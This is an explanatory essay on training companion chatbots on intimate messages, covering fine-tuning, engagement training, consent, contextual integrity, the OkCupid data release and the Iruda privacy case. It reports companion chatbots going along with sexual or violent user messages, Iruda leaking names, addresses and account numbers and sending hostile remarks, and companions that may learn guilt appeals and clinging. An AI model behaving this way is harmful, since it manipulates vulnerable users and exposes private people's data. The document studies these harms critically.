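# Training Companion Models on Intimate Conversations: Consent, Memorisation and Learned Relational Behaviour

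## What companion models are and how conversations train them

A companion model is a language model that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks such as coding or search. Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, which they learn to do from examples of human writing. Intimate conversations are an obvious source of examples for a companion model. These are messages written to a person or a chatbot in a romantic, sexual, therapeutic or confessional setting. Several developers have trained chatbots on such messages. In most known cases, people wrote the messages for some other purpose.

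The two best-known services are Replika, which opened to the public in 2017 and gives each user one companion, and Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, put the platform at more than 10 million characters and over 20 million monthly users. Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Nomi compete with them. xAI offers a character called Ani through Grok, Meta hosts user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye serve the Chinese market. There are also dozens of tiny sites. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes one, Seewa AI, which a single developer in Paris built in three weeks.

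The best recent figure for use across all of these comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 33% of them had used AI as a companion. This figure covers AI in general, not only companion apps.

A chatbot is a companion because of how the company offers it, not because of any one style of reply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how three systems respond to users in vulnerable moments. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1 split its replies between advice and questions, while Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI showed no dominant type of reply, which makes sense for a platform with millions of different characters.

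### From general text to a companion

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on a very large body of general text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next word a little better. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, those examples are dialogues.

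Both stages lower the same quantity, the loss. For every word that the model is supposed to produce, take the probability that the model gave to that word, take the logarithm, and flip the sign. Then add up the results:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $T$ is the set of positions that count as targets. Real systems use tokens, which are often pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same. A word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the target words higher probabilities.

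In pretraining, $T$ normally covers every word. In fine-tuning on dialogue, the developer chooses which words it covers, and this choice strongly affects how a companion behaves. Suppose a couple's chat contains four messages. Ana writes that she's going to bed. Ben answers, "Already? You only just got here." Ana apologises and says it has been a long day. Ben writes, "Fine, I'll sit here on my own then." Ben's last line is a guilt appeal, a message that makes the other person feel at fault for leaving, refusing or not replying. Using Ben's words as the target raises the probability of a guilt appeal after someone says goodnight, while using Ana's raises the probability of an apology. Both choices use the same file and expose the couple's privacy equally, because the other speaker's messages still go in as context. But the model imitates a different speaker in each case, so it learns a different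 relational behaviour, meaning a way of acting towards the other party.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) made this switch on a large scale in *Flipping the Dialogue*, training models on the human turns in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. On turns by users whose conversations were not in the training set, fine-tuning reduced the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter base model (the exponential of its average loss per token) from 98.29 to 5.60. The researchers also trained the models to predict a marker for the end of the conversation, and the resulting models were better at ending chats than ordinary assistants instructed to play a user. The experiment shows that when a model ends a conversation depends on whose turns the developer trains it on, but most of the conversations were not intimate, so it provides no evidence about jealousy or clinging.

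The text in the assistant's slot doesn't have to be an assistant's answer either. *When Detection Fails* (2025) fine-tuned several models to write like people on social media by putting human-written tweets where the assistant's answer would normally go. The OpenAI models were fine-tuned through an online interface that the paper says non-technical users could easily operate, and training the smaller one cost $3 per million tokens.

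Imitation can only bring a model closer to its examples, so developers also collect judgements of the model's own replies to improve it further. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for its social chatbots, starting from its pretrained model Llama 3.1. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta used these choices to train a preference model, a separate network that gives each reply a score $r$. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen reply's score increases relative to the rejected reply's.

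Meta then sampled conversations from its live services, generated several candidate replies to each, and fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring reply if it passed a threshold. Next, it used reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes replies and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Meta also trained networks on user behaviour and used two of them to help select the fine-tuning examples. One predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and the other predicted whether the user would give a thumbs up. This is a form of engagement training, which adjusts a model to produce replies that keep people chatting or bring them back.

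In this procedure, the user's private words are mainly context, and the model learns to imitate a reply from another model. A conversation can therefore shape a companion even if the companion never copies a line of it.

The remaining influence, the prompt, involves no training. On Character.AI, a character's creator writes a name, a description, a definition and a greeting, and the platform gives these to the model as instructions at the time of use. Users often call this training, and *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) collected posts in which they explain how they "train" a character with a paragraph of traits, sample dialogue or edits to its replies. The model's weights don't change, and a different prompt gives a different character. A boyfriend character on such a platform may be possessive simply because someone asked for that, which makes it harder to establish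 where a behaviour came from.

Training can set a model's manner more firmly than instructions can. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, found that fine-tuning worked better than written instructions at getting models to answer in a natural, spoken style, even with only 100 examples. Tone of voice is much simpler than a way of conducting a relationship, but the result suggests that a developer wouldn't need a huge archive of intimate conversations to change how a model sounds.

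### Stored sentences and new ones

Everything so far concerns generative models, which compose a reply word by word. Many older chatbots used retrieval instead. When a message arrives, a retrieval system scores each sentence in a stored list on how well it would answer the message, then sends the best one unchanged.

The difference matters for privacy. If a model picks its replies from a list taken from private chats, every reply is a sentence somebody wrote in private, including any name or address the developer didn't remove. But the developer can find and delete that sentence. A generative model has no such list. Each training message slightly changed a vast number of its weights. Most of its output is new text, but it sometimes reproduces a whole training sentence. Because there is no stored line to delete, the sure way to remove one person's messages is to train the model again without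 them.

### Why developers want real dialogue

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by having language models write the training conversations, but these conversations don't read like people talking. *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) compares messages that ten people exchanged with partners over three weeks to LoCoMo, in which language models play both sides. The people made typos, wrote "dunno" and "imo", and sent an average of 2.31 messages in a row before getting a reply. They grew closer gradually, and their emotions varied more. The simulated speakers tended to start out intimate and stay cheerful, with too much empathy even when the topic was bad news.

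Lee and colleagues then tested whether a model could pick up one person's manner. For each speaker, they fine-tuned a model on one of that person's conversations, tested it on the other, and compared the predicted messages with the real ones. Agreement on whether a message reflects on the speaker's own feelings or thoughts rose from 62% to 77%, and agreement on whether it asks a clarifying or follow-up question rose from 40% to 62%. The wording came no closer to the originals, and neither did the level of intimacy, which the researchers attribute to intimacy being something two people build together. For companions, this is both encouraging and worrying, because a few weeks of chat were enough to transfer some conversational habits, good or bad. But the participants were ten Americans aged 18 to 25, and the guidelines asked for friendly small talk, so the study did not test more difficult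 conversations such as breakups.

Training is meant to produce a companion that people find worth talking to, and some people do. Students who used Replika, a lonelier group than students in general, told researchers that it gave them social support. Gault reports that in the Gallup survey, almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% in Poland. In most countries, a middling rating was the most common. People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI or using AI makes them lonelier. These findings show that some people feel they benefit, but not whether the benefits depend on training with real intimate text.

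### Where the intimate text comes from

Developers get intimate text from four kinds of source, which differ mainly in what the writers had reason to expect.

Scraping is the automated copying of text from a site or service without an arrangement with the people who wrote it. Much of the web text used in pretraining is scraped, including confessional posts. Researchers also assemble dialogue collections from public platforms. Lee and colleagues list one from Reddit and another from social media more broadly.

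Companies get other messages from people using a different service. A person might submit a chat with a partner to an app that comments on the relationship, or write to a counsellor through a helpline. If the company later trains a chatbot on those records, it is repurposing text it already had rather than scraping it.

The third source is a platform's own logs, which a companion service accumulates just by running. Meta drew on its logs after applying filters meant to remove identifying details, and Nie and colleagues describe annotators working from complete conversation histories, so people may read these chats as part of training. Small operators may face even fewer barriers to reading them. Seewa AI assured users that "What happens between you and your companion stays between you", yet the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that its developer could open every conversation and did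 read them. The Bureau did not report that the developer trained on the conversations, but a developer who can read a log can usually train on it too.

Finally, some people write conversations for training or research. EmpatheticDialogues contains about 25,000 dialogues by 810 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and each dialogue is about a situation tied to one of 32 emotions. *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (2024) used it as its human sample. The participants in REALTALK signed release forms. People who write for a dataset know that strangers will read it, which makes consent simplest here but the conversations somewhat less natural.

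### What the platforms disclose

Users have little chance of finding out which of these sources a given companion was trained on. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic platforms: Grok's Ani, Nomi, Replika, Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye. Only Grok's policy names a pretraining source, "publicly available information on the internet", which rules out very little. The other five companies disclose only that they may use what users write to "train", "optimise" or "improve" their systems.

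Three of the six services let users refuse training on their conversations. Grok has a switch in its settings, Zhumengdao requires users to contact the company, and Maoxiang allows either. Nomi, Replika and Xingye do not offer a way to refuse. Replika's terms give it a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" licence over user content, and Nomi's terms allow user content to be used in a financing or sale of the service.

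Zhan and colleagues argue that broad licences of this sort cancel out the opt-outs. That seems too strong, because a company can hold a broad licence and still honour an opt-out from training, and the study examined documents, not what companies do with chats. Their point about timing is harder to rebut. Users consent when they register, before they have formed any attachment, and then disclose more as the attachment grows. An opt-out generally covers only later chats, so someone who opts out after a year can't withdraw that year's chats from training.

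It is less clear how much of this is specific to romantic chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that general AI services have similar clauses, and they did not compare the two systematically. The lack of information about training data isn't new, though. When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed eleven romantic chatbots earlier, it asked what data the chatbots had been trained on and whether users could opt out, and found very few answers.

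Training a chatbot on intimate conversations raises three questions. The first is about consent. Who agreed to this use of the text, and does that use fit the setting in which people shared it? The theory of contextual integrity judges that fit by the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms of sharing. The second question is about memorisation, which occurs when a model stores particular training text in a way that lets someone reproduce or detect it. How much private text can researchers extract word for word, and how much can they detect as part of the training set? The third question is about behavioural contamination, which occurs when a model learns unwanted behaviour from its training examples and shows it in use. Does the model learn habits such as guilt-tripping and clinging from the people in the text?

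## Contextual integrity and the OkCupid data release

Consent alone is a poor guide to whether someone may reuse intimate messages. Users of companion apps have nearly always accepted some terms of service, and people who write on public sites have usually agreed to nothing specific. Contextual integrity, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), is a fuller test.

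In this theory, privacy depends on whether information travels in ways that fit the setting, not on whether it stays secret. People routinely tell doctors, banks and friends personal things, and this is fine as long as the information is passed on only in ways that suit those relationships. A friend who repeats the details of your troubled marriage to others has wronged you, even though you told the friend freely.

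### Five parameters and a second step

Nissenbaum calls any transfer of personal information from one party to another a flow. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is passed).

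*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015) uses the example of a mortgage application. You are the subject, the credit bureau is the sender and the bank is the recipient. The type of information is whatever a credit report contains, and the transmission principle is that you signed a waiver. If the bureau sent the same report to your employer, only the recipient would change, but the flow might no longer be acceptable.

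Whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of its context. Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or the family, with its own roles, purposes and expectations. Some of its norms are laws and others are unwritten habits. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, and others include confidentiality, reciprocity, sale and legal duty. The theory therefore differs from the "notice and choice" approach of most websites, which treats any practice as fine if the company announced it and the user could refuse.

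A flow of information that breaks an established norm counts as a violation only provisionally, because otherwise no new practice could be an improvement. The second step compares the new flow with the old one by how each affects the interests of the people involved, how well each upholds general values such as fairness and freedom, and how well each serves the purposes of the setting.

The last comparison makes the theory distinctive. Patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine and can harm other people too. Nissenbaum accepts that the same reasoning may justify passing a patient's information to public health officials to contain a disease, even if the patient objects. She starts by giving the old norm the benefit of the doubt, because it probably reflects a compromise that people have already reached.

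### What the OkCupid release changed

In May 2016 two Danish master's students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published data on almost 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They put the file on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share data. Hackett reported in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (2016) that a program had scraped the data from November 2014 to March 2015. The students had no arrangement with the users, and Kirkegaard said he had not asked the company either.

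The file included usernames, political leanings, drug use and sexual details, but no real names or photographs. Before the release, anyone could find many users' basic profiles through Google. Fewer people could see a user's answers to OkCupid's matching questions, because they had to log in and have answered the same question themselves. Users could also mark an answer as private, which kept the scraper from collecting it.

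| Parameter | On OkCupid | In the released file |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The same user |
| Sender | The user, through the site | Two students unknown to the user |
| Recipient | Anyone, for many basic profiles; for answers, members who had answered the same question | Anyone with the file |
| Type of information | Details and answers given to find a match | A research table with one row per person and about 2,600 columns |
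| Transmission principle | An answer in exchange for an answer, which the user could hide or delete | No conditions |

Only the subject stayed the same. The login rule had in effect required reciprocity, because members learned how someone had answered an intimate question only if they had answered it too. The change in this transmission principle is easy to miss because the rule looks like a technicality.

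The type of information also changed more than a list of the columns suggests, because the students' paper combined 14 of the dating questions into a test of cognitive ability and compared the scores with religious belief. People who answered those questions to find a partner hadn't obviously agreed to an intelligence test. Nissenbaum compares deriving new personal data from simpler data to a food chain, and asks whether the norms for the simpler data are enough to govern the derived data.

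### The defence that the data were already public

The draft paper anticipated objections by arguing that all the data were or had been public, so the release "merely presents it in a more useful form". Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016) gave a longer defence in *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset*. They argued that OkCupid's terms warned users that anything they submitted "might potentially be publicly accessible", that users could have answered privately but most chose not to, and that other people had scraped the site before with little protest. The students also compared their work to taking pictures in an ordinary pub, where nobody expects privacy.

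Zimmer (2016), in *Wired Editorial*, called the defence that "the data is already public" an all-too-familiar way to gloss over ethical problems. The defence is still worth examining point by point because it would cover a great deal of training data, including the public web text that Grok's privacy policy mentions.

The defence holds for many of the basic profiles, which strangers could already read, but it is much weaker for the answers. Users could only show an answer to members or to nobody, so leaving it visible is little evidence that they would have accepted showing it to the whole world. The terms of service warned that information might get out, but that warning didn't give anyone permission to release it. OkCupid told Hackett that the release violated those terms.

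The pub comparison has a similar problem. Nissenbaum discusses a close parallel, a video camera in a public place, whose defenders say that any passer-by could have seen the same people. But people in a public place can normally see who is looking at them, and the camera removes this reciprocity, as the scraper did.

The usernames added a risk of identification, although the students pointed out that they are pseudonyms. Hackett quoted Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought that someone could easily find the real names of over 10,000 of these users. Gorcenski, in *When Open Science Isn't*, objected that the complete usernames appeared alongside answers about sexual preferences and health habits. The students' own reasons for keeping the usernames show the risk, since they wanted researchers to be able to go back for profile text the students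 had forgotten to scrape, or match a person to a record in another scraped dataset.

The second step of Nissenbaum's method also counts against the release. Users bore the risk of exposure and had no say in it. Researchers gained a large free dataset, but Kirkegaard told Retraction Watch, in *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), that none of the paper's findings were new. A dating site also depends on honest answers, and people have a reason to lie or skip questions about sex and drugs if their answers may end up in a public file next to a username. That would make the matching worse for everyone. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but the same argument supports medical confidentiality.

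Researchers also had a less intrusive way to share such data. Kim and Escobedo-Land (2015) had released a different OkCupid dataset without usernames and with the company's permission, though that is not the same as users' consent. In 2021 they masked the data further by separating users' essays from their profiles, adding random noise to ages and removing locations. These changes suggest that leaving out usernames had not been enough.

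Brian Nosek, director of the Open Science Framework, told Retraction Watch that staff learned on a Wednesday that people might be identifiable from the file. Kirkegaard put it behind a password the next morning, and the site removed it on Friday after a review. OkCupid filed a copyright claim that evening, and the site closed the whole project while it dealt with the claim.

The students' paper came out half a year later. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær say that the Danish data protection agency asked questions and then dropped the case in July 2017. In July 2021 an account called Spyder IDE posted a copy of the data, *OKCupid Datasets*, on the data-sharing site Figshare, with 68,371 records and the description "public dataset". Someone who had deleted their OkCupid account years earlier could still be in it.

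### Companion chats that users posted themselves

Scraping can look quite different when people have chosen to show a conversation to strangers. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied chats with AI companions that users had posted on Reddit forums such as r/Replika and r/CharacterAI. The researchers obtained posts from January 2022 to December 2023 that others had already copied and shared through Academic Torrents, a service for sharing research data.

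The posts included 107,033 images, of which 39,554 showed chats with a chatbot. A model that can read images transcribed the screenshots and marked each message as the user's or the chatbot's. Annotators checked a sample of 200 and found the extraction about 90% accurate. The screenshots yielded 216,345 turns, in excerpts that averaged between five and six turns.

The purpose was to study emotional attachment and harm. Chatbots tended to match the user's emotions, negative as well as positive. When users wrote something sexual or violent, the chatbots played along about 60 to 70% of the time. That second result is less certain, because GPT-4.1 classified the replies, and only 61% of the labels that people checked were correct. People also tend to post their strangest chats, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

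The first of the two flows runs from the user to the forum. The user is both subject and sender, chose the excerpt, and knew that strangers would read it. This differs greatly from OkCupid, where members had to give an answer to see other members' answers. The other speaker in the conversation was software, so no second person's privacy was at stake, unlike with Iruda, a chatbot built from couples' private messages.

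More has changed in the second flow, from the forum to the dataset. The senders are now researchers, and the recipients are other researchers and anyone else who obtains the data. A picture that someone posted for a laugh has become searchable text with scores for emotion and harm. Chu and colleagues also inferred from overlaps in forum membership that companion users tend to be young men with "maladaptive coping styles". This describes communities, not named individuals, but people sharing a funny screenshot probably didn't expect a psychological judgement.

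The researchers say they used only public posts and comments, left out posts marked as deleted, removed usernames and identifiable metadata, and reported results in aggregate. They do not list asking the people who posted for permission among these safeguards, and removing usernames does not remove names typed in the chats themselves. The paper also does not keep entirely to aggregate results, since a table of examples quotes several users word for word, including one who told a chatbot about a plan to attempt suicide that night.

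Even so, the study does much better than the OkCupid release on the second step. Companion users could benefit from research on how chatbots respond to people in distress, and the forums exist partly so that users can compare experiences.

Publishing the dialogues as data is harder to justify than the study, because later users of the data may not share the study's purpose. Text already divided into user and chatbot turns is close to what a developer needs for fine-tuning. A companion trained on these chatbot turns would learn from many replies in which the chatbot went along with abuse.

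### How people rate the sharing of chatbot histories

All of this assumes that we know the norms, which researchers have to find out for conversations with machines. One way is to vary the parameters of a hypothetical information flow and ask people to rate it. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with 300 ChatGPT users in the United States in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*.

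Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features: the recipient, its location, the purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user knew or consented, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether software had removed identifying information. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them.

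Ratings averaged 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed the ratings from a baseline. In the baseline, a US hospital receives all of the user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI, after asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing identifying information. A star marks a statistically significant difference.

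| Scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rating | 41.4 | 62.4 |
| Recipient is a big tech company | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Recipient is a university social scientist | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Purpose is training future AI models | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Purpose is personalised advertising | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Only chats about social life and relationships | −1.5 | +1.3 |
| User informed, but not asked for consent | −0.4 | +0.2 |
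| User not informed | −4.2* | +2.4* |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4* | +1.1 |
| Identifying information not removed | −2.0* | +2.3* |

Tran and colleagues conclude that people care about safeguards such as consent and anonymity, and much less about who receives the data or why. Their results support a more pessimistic reading, because the baseline rating is only 41, below the midpoint of the scale, even with every safeguard in place. Removing them all lowers it to about 34. Consent also mattered less than their summary suggests. Telling users about the collection scored about as well as asking for their consent, and most of the difference came from not telling them at all.

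The result does not fit well with contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient matters. The survey was probably large enough to detect a four-point difference between a hospital and a technology company. One explanation is that participants objected to sharing with any outsider. Consistent with this, the same people gave an average answer of 63 when asked whether they would give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personal replies. The two questions are too different to compare directly, and the second offered a benefit, but people may well care about whether their data leaves the service and not about which kind of outsider receives it.

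People may also stop noticing the details when they read 30 similar scenarios. The participants were ChatGPT users, and 21% said they discussed personal relationships with it, while 6% said they discussed sexual topics. People who have spent a year talking to a companion may feel differently about who sees their chats.

### Unsettled norms and bad norms

Contextual integrity works best where people broadly agree about a setting, as they do about medicine. Nobody has settled what kind of setting a companion chat is. It might resemble a talk with a friend, a diary, a therapy session or the use of a commercial service, and each comparison brings different norms. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) describes privacy norms for AI as still emerging. It also notes that what people say about privacy often doesn't match what they do, which is a reason for caution about surveys.

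Nissenbaum once recommended comparing each new flow with an older one, but she later recognised that many new practices have no sensible predecessor. Her answer is that in those cases an analyst can set out the five parameters and go straight to interests, values and purposes. This makes the method usable where norms are missing, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on what the analyst takes the purpose of the setting to be, and a company and its users may disagree about that.

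Nissenbaum's earlier work partly helps with this disagreement. She rejected the argument, made by several technology companies, that context should mean a company's business model and that the company's practices should therefore shape what people expect. Her objection was that this lets a business set its own rules. Applied to companions, her argument means that the relevant purposes are those of friendship or confiding, not a firm's wish for more training data.

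Some evidence suggests that users already think this way. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts about companion apps. Users resisted identity checks that seemed excessive for a companion, and came to see their chats as something like a diary. The researchers searched for posts about privacy, so the sample overrepresents people who worry about it. The paper's main criticism of existing theories, including contextual integrity, is that they do not fully capture how the risks change over the course of a relationship. For example, a chat that began as a joke can become a record of someone's grief, even though the sender and recipient stay the same.

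Established norms can also be bad. The expectation that what happens in a marriage stays private has protected many violent partners. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Contexts are Political*, argue that contextual integrity needs a better account of power, and borrow one from a branch of sociology that explains social settings through competition between established groups and challengers. Nissenbaum concedes that an old norm may simply be the one that suited the powerful. She answers that the norm gets only a presumption in its favour, and that examining interests, values and purposes can expose an unjust convention as well as a harmful innovation.

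That is a fair answer in principle, but it depends on someone carrying out the second step. If companion services train on private chats by default for long enough, users will come to expect it, and an analyst who checks only what users expect will find no violation.

The theory also lacks a separate parameter for how information is used, which matters directly for training. If a company fine-tunes a companion on chats it already holds, the subject, sender, recipient and type of information stay the same, and only the use is new. An analyst could treat a limit on use as part of the transmission principle, but the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to make use its own parameter. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a takeover can give a company data it could not otherwise have obtained from the original holder. Character.AI's users faced a similar transfer in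 late 2026, when the bankrupt company auctioned its platform and announced that adult users' data would move with it.

When use is counted as a parameter of an information flow, training on a private chat is a new flow even if the chat never leaves the company. If the trained model can repeat part of the chat to another user, the recipient has changed as well.

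## Iruda: a chatbot built from couples' private messages

In South Korea, a chatbot called Iruda answered its users with sentences that other people had written in private messages. Its developer, Scatter Lab, had collected the messages through two apps that analysed people's relationships. The country's privacy regulator penalised the company in 2021, and in 2025 a court ordered it to compensate users.

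### From dating advice to a chatbot

The apps were called Science of Love and Text At. People gave Science of Love their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and received dating advice based on them. Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* put Science of Love's downloads in Korea at 2.3 million. Because users had submitted the conversations themselves, Scatter Lab's later use of them was repurposing rather than scraping.

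The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a think tank's account of the regulator's decision, puts the scale at about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, or more than 15,000 messages per user. A couple exchanging 40 messages a day would take over a year to write that many. The 600,000 figure counts only people who used the apps. Every conversation had at least one other writer, and Kim reports that Scatter Lab did not get that person's consent.

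Scatter Lab openly advertised its collection of KakaoTalk messages, which it put at a round 10 billion, as a strength of its technology. But according to Kim, people who used the app for advice did not know that their messages were going into AI services.

Iruda opened on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, in the character of a 20-year-old college student. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that it had 320,000 users by early January, 85% of them teenagers. It passed 750,000 users within a month of launch. By then people were complaining about racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and users of Science of Love were protesting that their chats seemed to have leaked. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

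### Two uses of the same messages

Iruda was a retrieval chatbot. In outline, such a system chooses its reply like this:

$$\text{reply} = \underset{s \in D}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(c, s)$$

Here $D$ is the list of stored sentences and $c$ is the conversation so far. A trained network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, scores how well each sentence $s$ would answer $c$. The chatbot sends the sentence with the highest score.

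Scatter Lab used KakaoTalk messages for both the model and the list. It trained the model on all 9.4 billion messages. Chat logs suit this training because they show how people replied to each other. For the list, the company took about 100 million messages, roughly 1% of the total, written by women in their twenties, presumably to match the character. As in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the developer decided whose side of the conversation the chatbot would speak from.

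Iruda could repeat a real person's sentence, including a phone number, because it was designed to send real sentences from the list word for word, not because it had memorised them.

Cleaning the list would have helped, but even a very good filter leaves a lot behind in a list this large. If a filter missed identifying details in one stored sentence out of every 100,000, a list of 100 million would still contain 1,000 such sentences. Retrieval also tends to select those sentences when a user asks for personal details. When someone asks Iruda where she lives, the system searches for the sentence that best answers the question, and that may well be one containing somebody's address.

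### The leaked details and the hostile remarks

According to Kim, the reuse of the messages became known because Iruda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Choi reported that account holders' names appeared alongside the numbers. In Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, the complaints are about phone numbers and addresses.

Iruda could only send what was on the list, so an address in a reply had almost certainly been in somebody's message. An address in a generative model's output proves little by itself, because the model can invent a plausible one. It is harder to say whose address Iruda sent, since it might have belonged to the woman who wrote the message, to her partner or to a restaurant.

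The hostile remarks are harder to trace. Their wording must also have come from the stored messages, but the hostility may not have. Suppose a user asks Iruda what she thinks of gay people and she replies, "Ugh, I can't stand them." The woman who wrote that may have meant gay people, in which case the prejudice was in the data. Or she may have meant her upstairs neighbours, and the network made a harmless sentence hostile by using it to answer this question. A third possibility is that the network had learned from billions of friendly chats that people usually agree with each other, and so favoured sentences that agreed with whatever a prejudiced user had just written.

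To tell these apart, someone would have to find the original message and read what came before it. The list didn't include that context, because Scatter Lab had stored each sentence separately from its conversation. The source chats could have provided the answer, but the regulator was investigating how Scatter Lab handled personal data, not where Iruda's opinions came from.

The same uncertainty applies to relational behaviour. If a woman had once written to her boyfriend "You never have time for me any more", Iruda could have sent her words as a guilt appeal to a teenager who had just said goodnight, without having learned anything about guilt. Clinging could plausibly pass from couples' messages into a companion this way, but the complaints about Iruda were about prejudice and privacy, and they don't show how often it clung.

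### Scatter Lab's defences

Scatter Lab first defended itself by arguing that users had consented. The apps' privacy policy mentioned that the company would use their information for "new service development". The company apologised for not telling users specifically about the new use but, according to The Asia Business Daily, maintained that there was "no legal issue" with the consent itself.

The company's other defences were technical. According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, it said that it had removed identifying details from the database, that the database consisted of separate sentences, and that the model could not leak anything because it stored what it had learned as vectors (lists of numbers).

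The reports of leaked account numbers contradict the first of these claims. The second is partly true, because breaking a conversation into single sentences makes it much harder for a stranger to piece together a couple's quarrel. But a sentence containing a name and an account number identifies someone on its own, and a former boyfriend might recognise a sentence even without a name in it.

The point about vectors, even if entirely true, applies only to the network that scored the sentences. The list had to contain readable text because Iruda sent that text to people.

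On 15 January 2021 Scatter Lab promised to discard both Iruda's database and the model as soon as the official investigations ended. But it would delete the original chats from Science of Love and Text At only for users who asked. Many of the people in those chats had stopped using the apps or had never heard of them, so they were unlikely to ask.

Users wanted the company to destroy all the KakaoTalk data, but some also wanted to sue and needed the data as evidence. Kang reports that 286 people had signed up for a group lawsuit by the time the formal steps began. They asked for both the 10 billion messages and the 100 million in Iruda's database to be preserved, because they feared they couldn't prove the harm without them.

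### The regulator's decision

The Personal Information Protection Commission opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. It was the first time that it had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. It found eight violations, which Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, described:

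| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Science of Love and Text At | Failed to inform users clearly and get their clear consent |
| | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| | Failed to delete or set apart the data of people inactive for over a year |
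| Iruda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| | Used KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them |
| GitHub | Published details that could identify people |

More than half of the violations would have been violations even if Iruda had never existed. Several involve routine data handling, such as failing to delete the records of people who leave. But these failures made the reuse worse, because a company that never deletes anything has more to train on, including the chats of people who thought they had left.

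The central question was whether people had consented to this use of their messages through the phrase "new service development" in Scatter Lab's privacy policy. The company treated logging in as agreement to the policy. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, sets out the Commission's reasoning in most detail. The Commission did not accept that people had agreed, by logging in, to a new service that could reveal their conversations to others. They could not have foreseen from the phrase that their messages would help to build and run a chatbot. They had lost control over their information and faced harm they could not predict. The Commission therefore concluded that the company had used the messages beyond their original purpose.

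This use of private messages raises two arguments, one about exposure and one about foreseeability. The exposure argument is strongest against a chatbot like Iruda that sends real sentences from users' messages, and a developer whose model never repeated a line could answer it. The foreseeability argument would still apply to that developer, because someone who wants advice about a boyfriend doesn't expect to train a chatbot. The Commission also counted the training, not just the replies, as use beyond the original purpose. Contextual integrity leads to much the same conclusion, because users had shared their messages in return for advice and the company did not keep to that condition.

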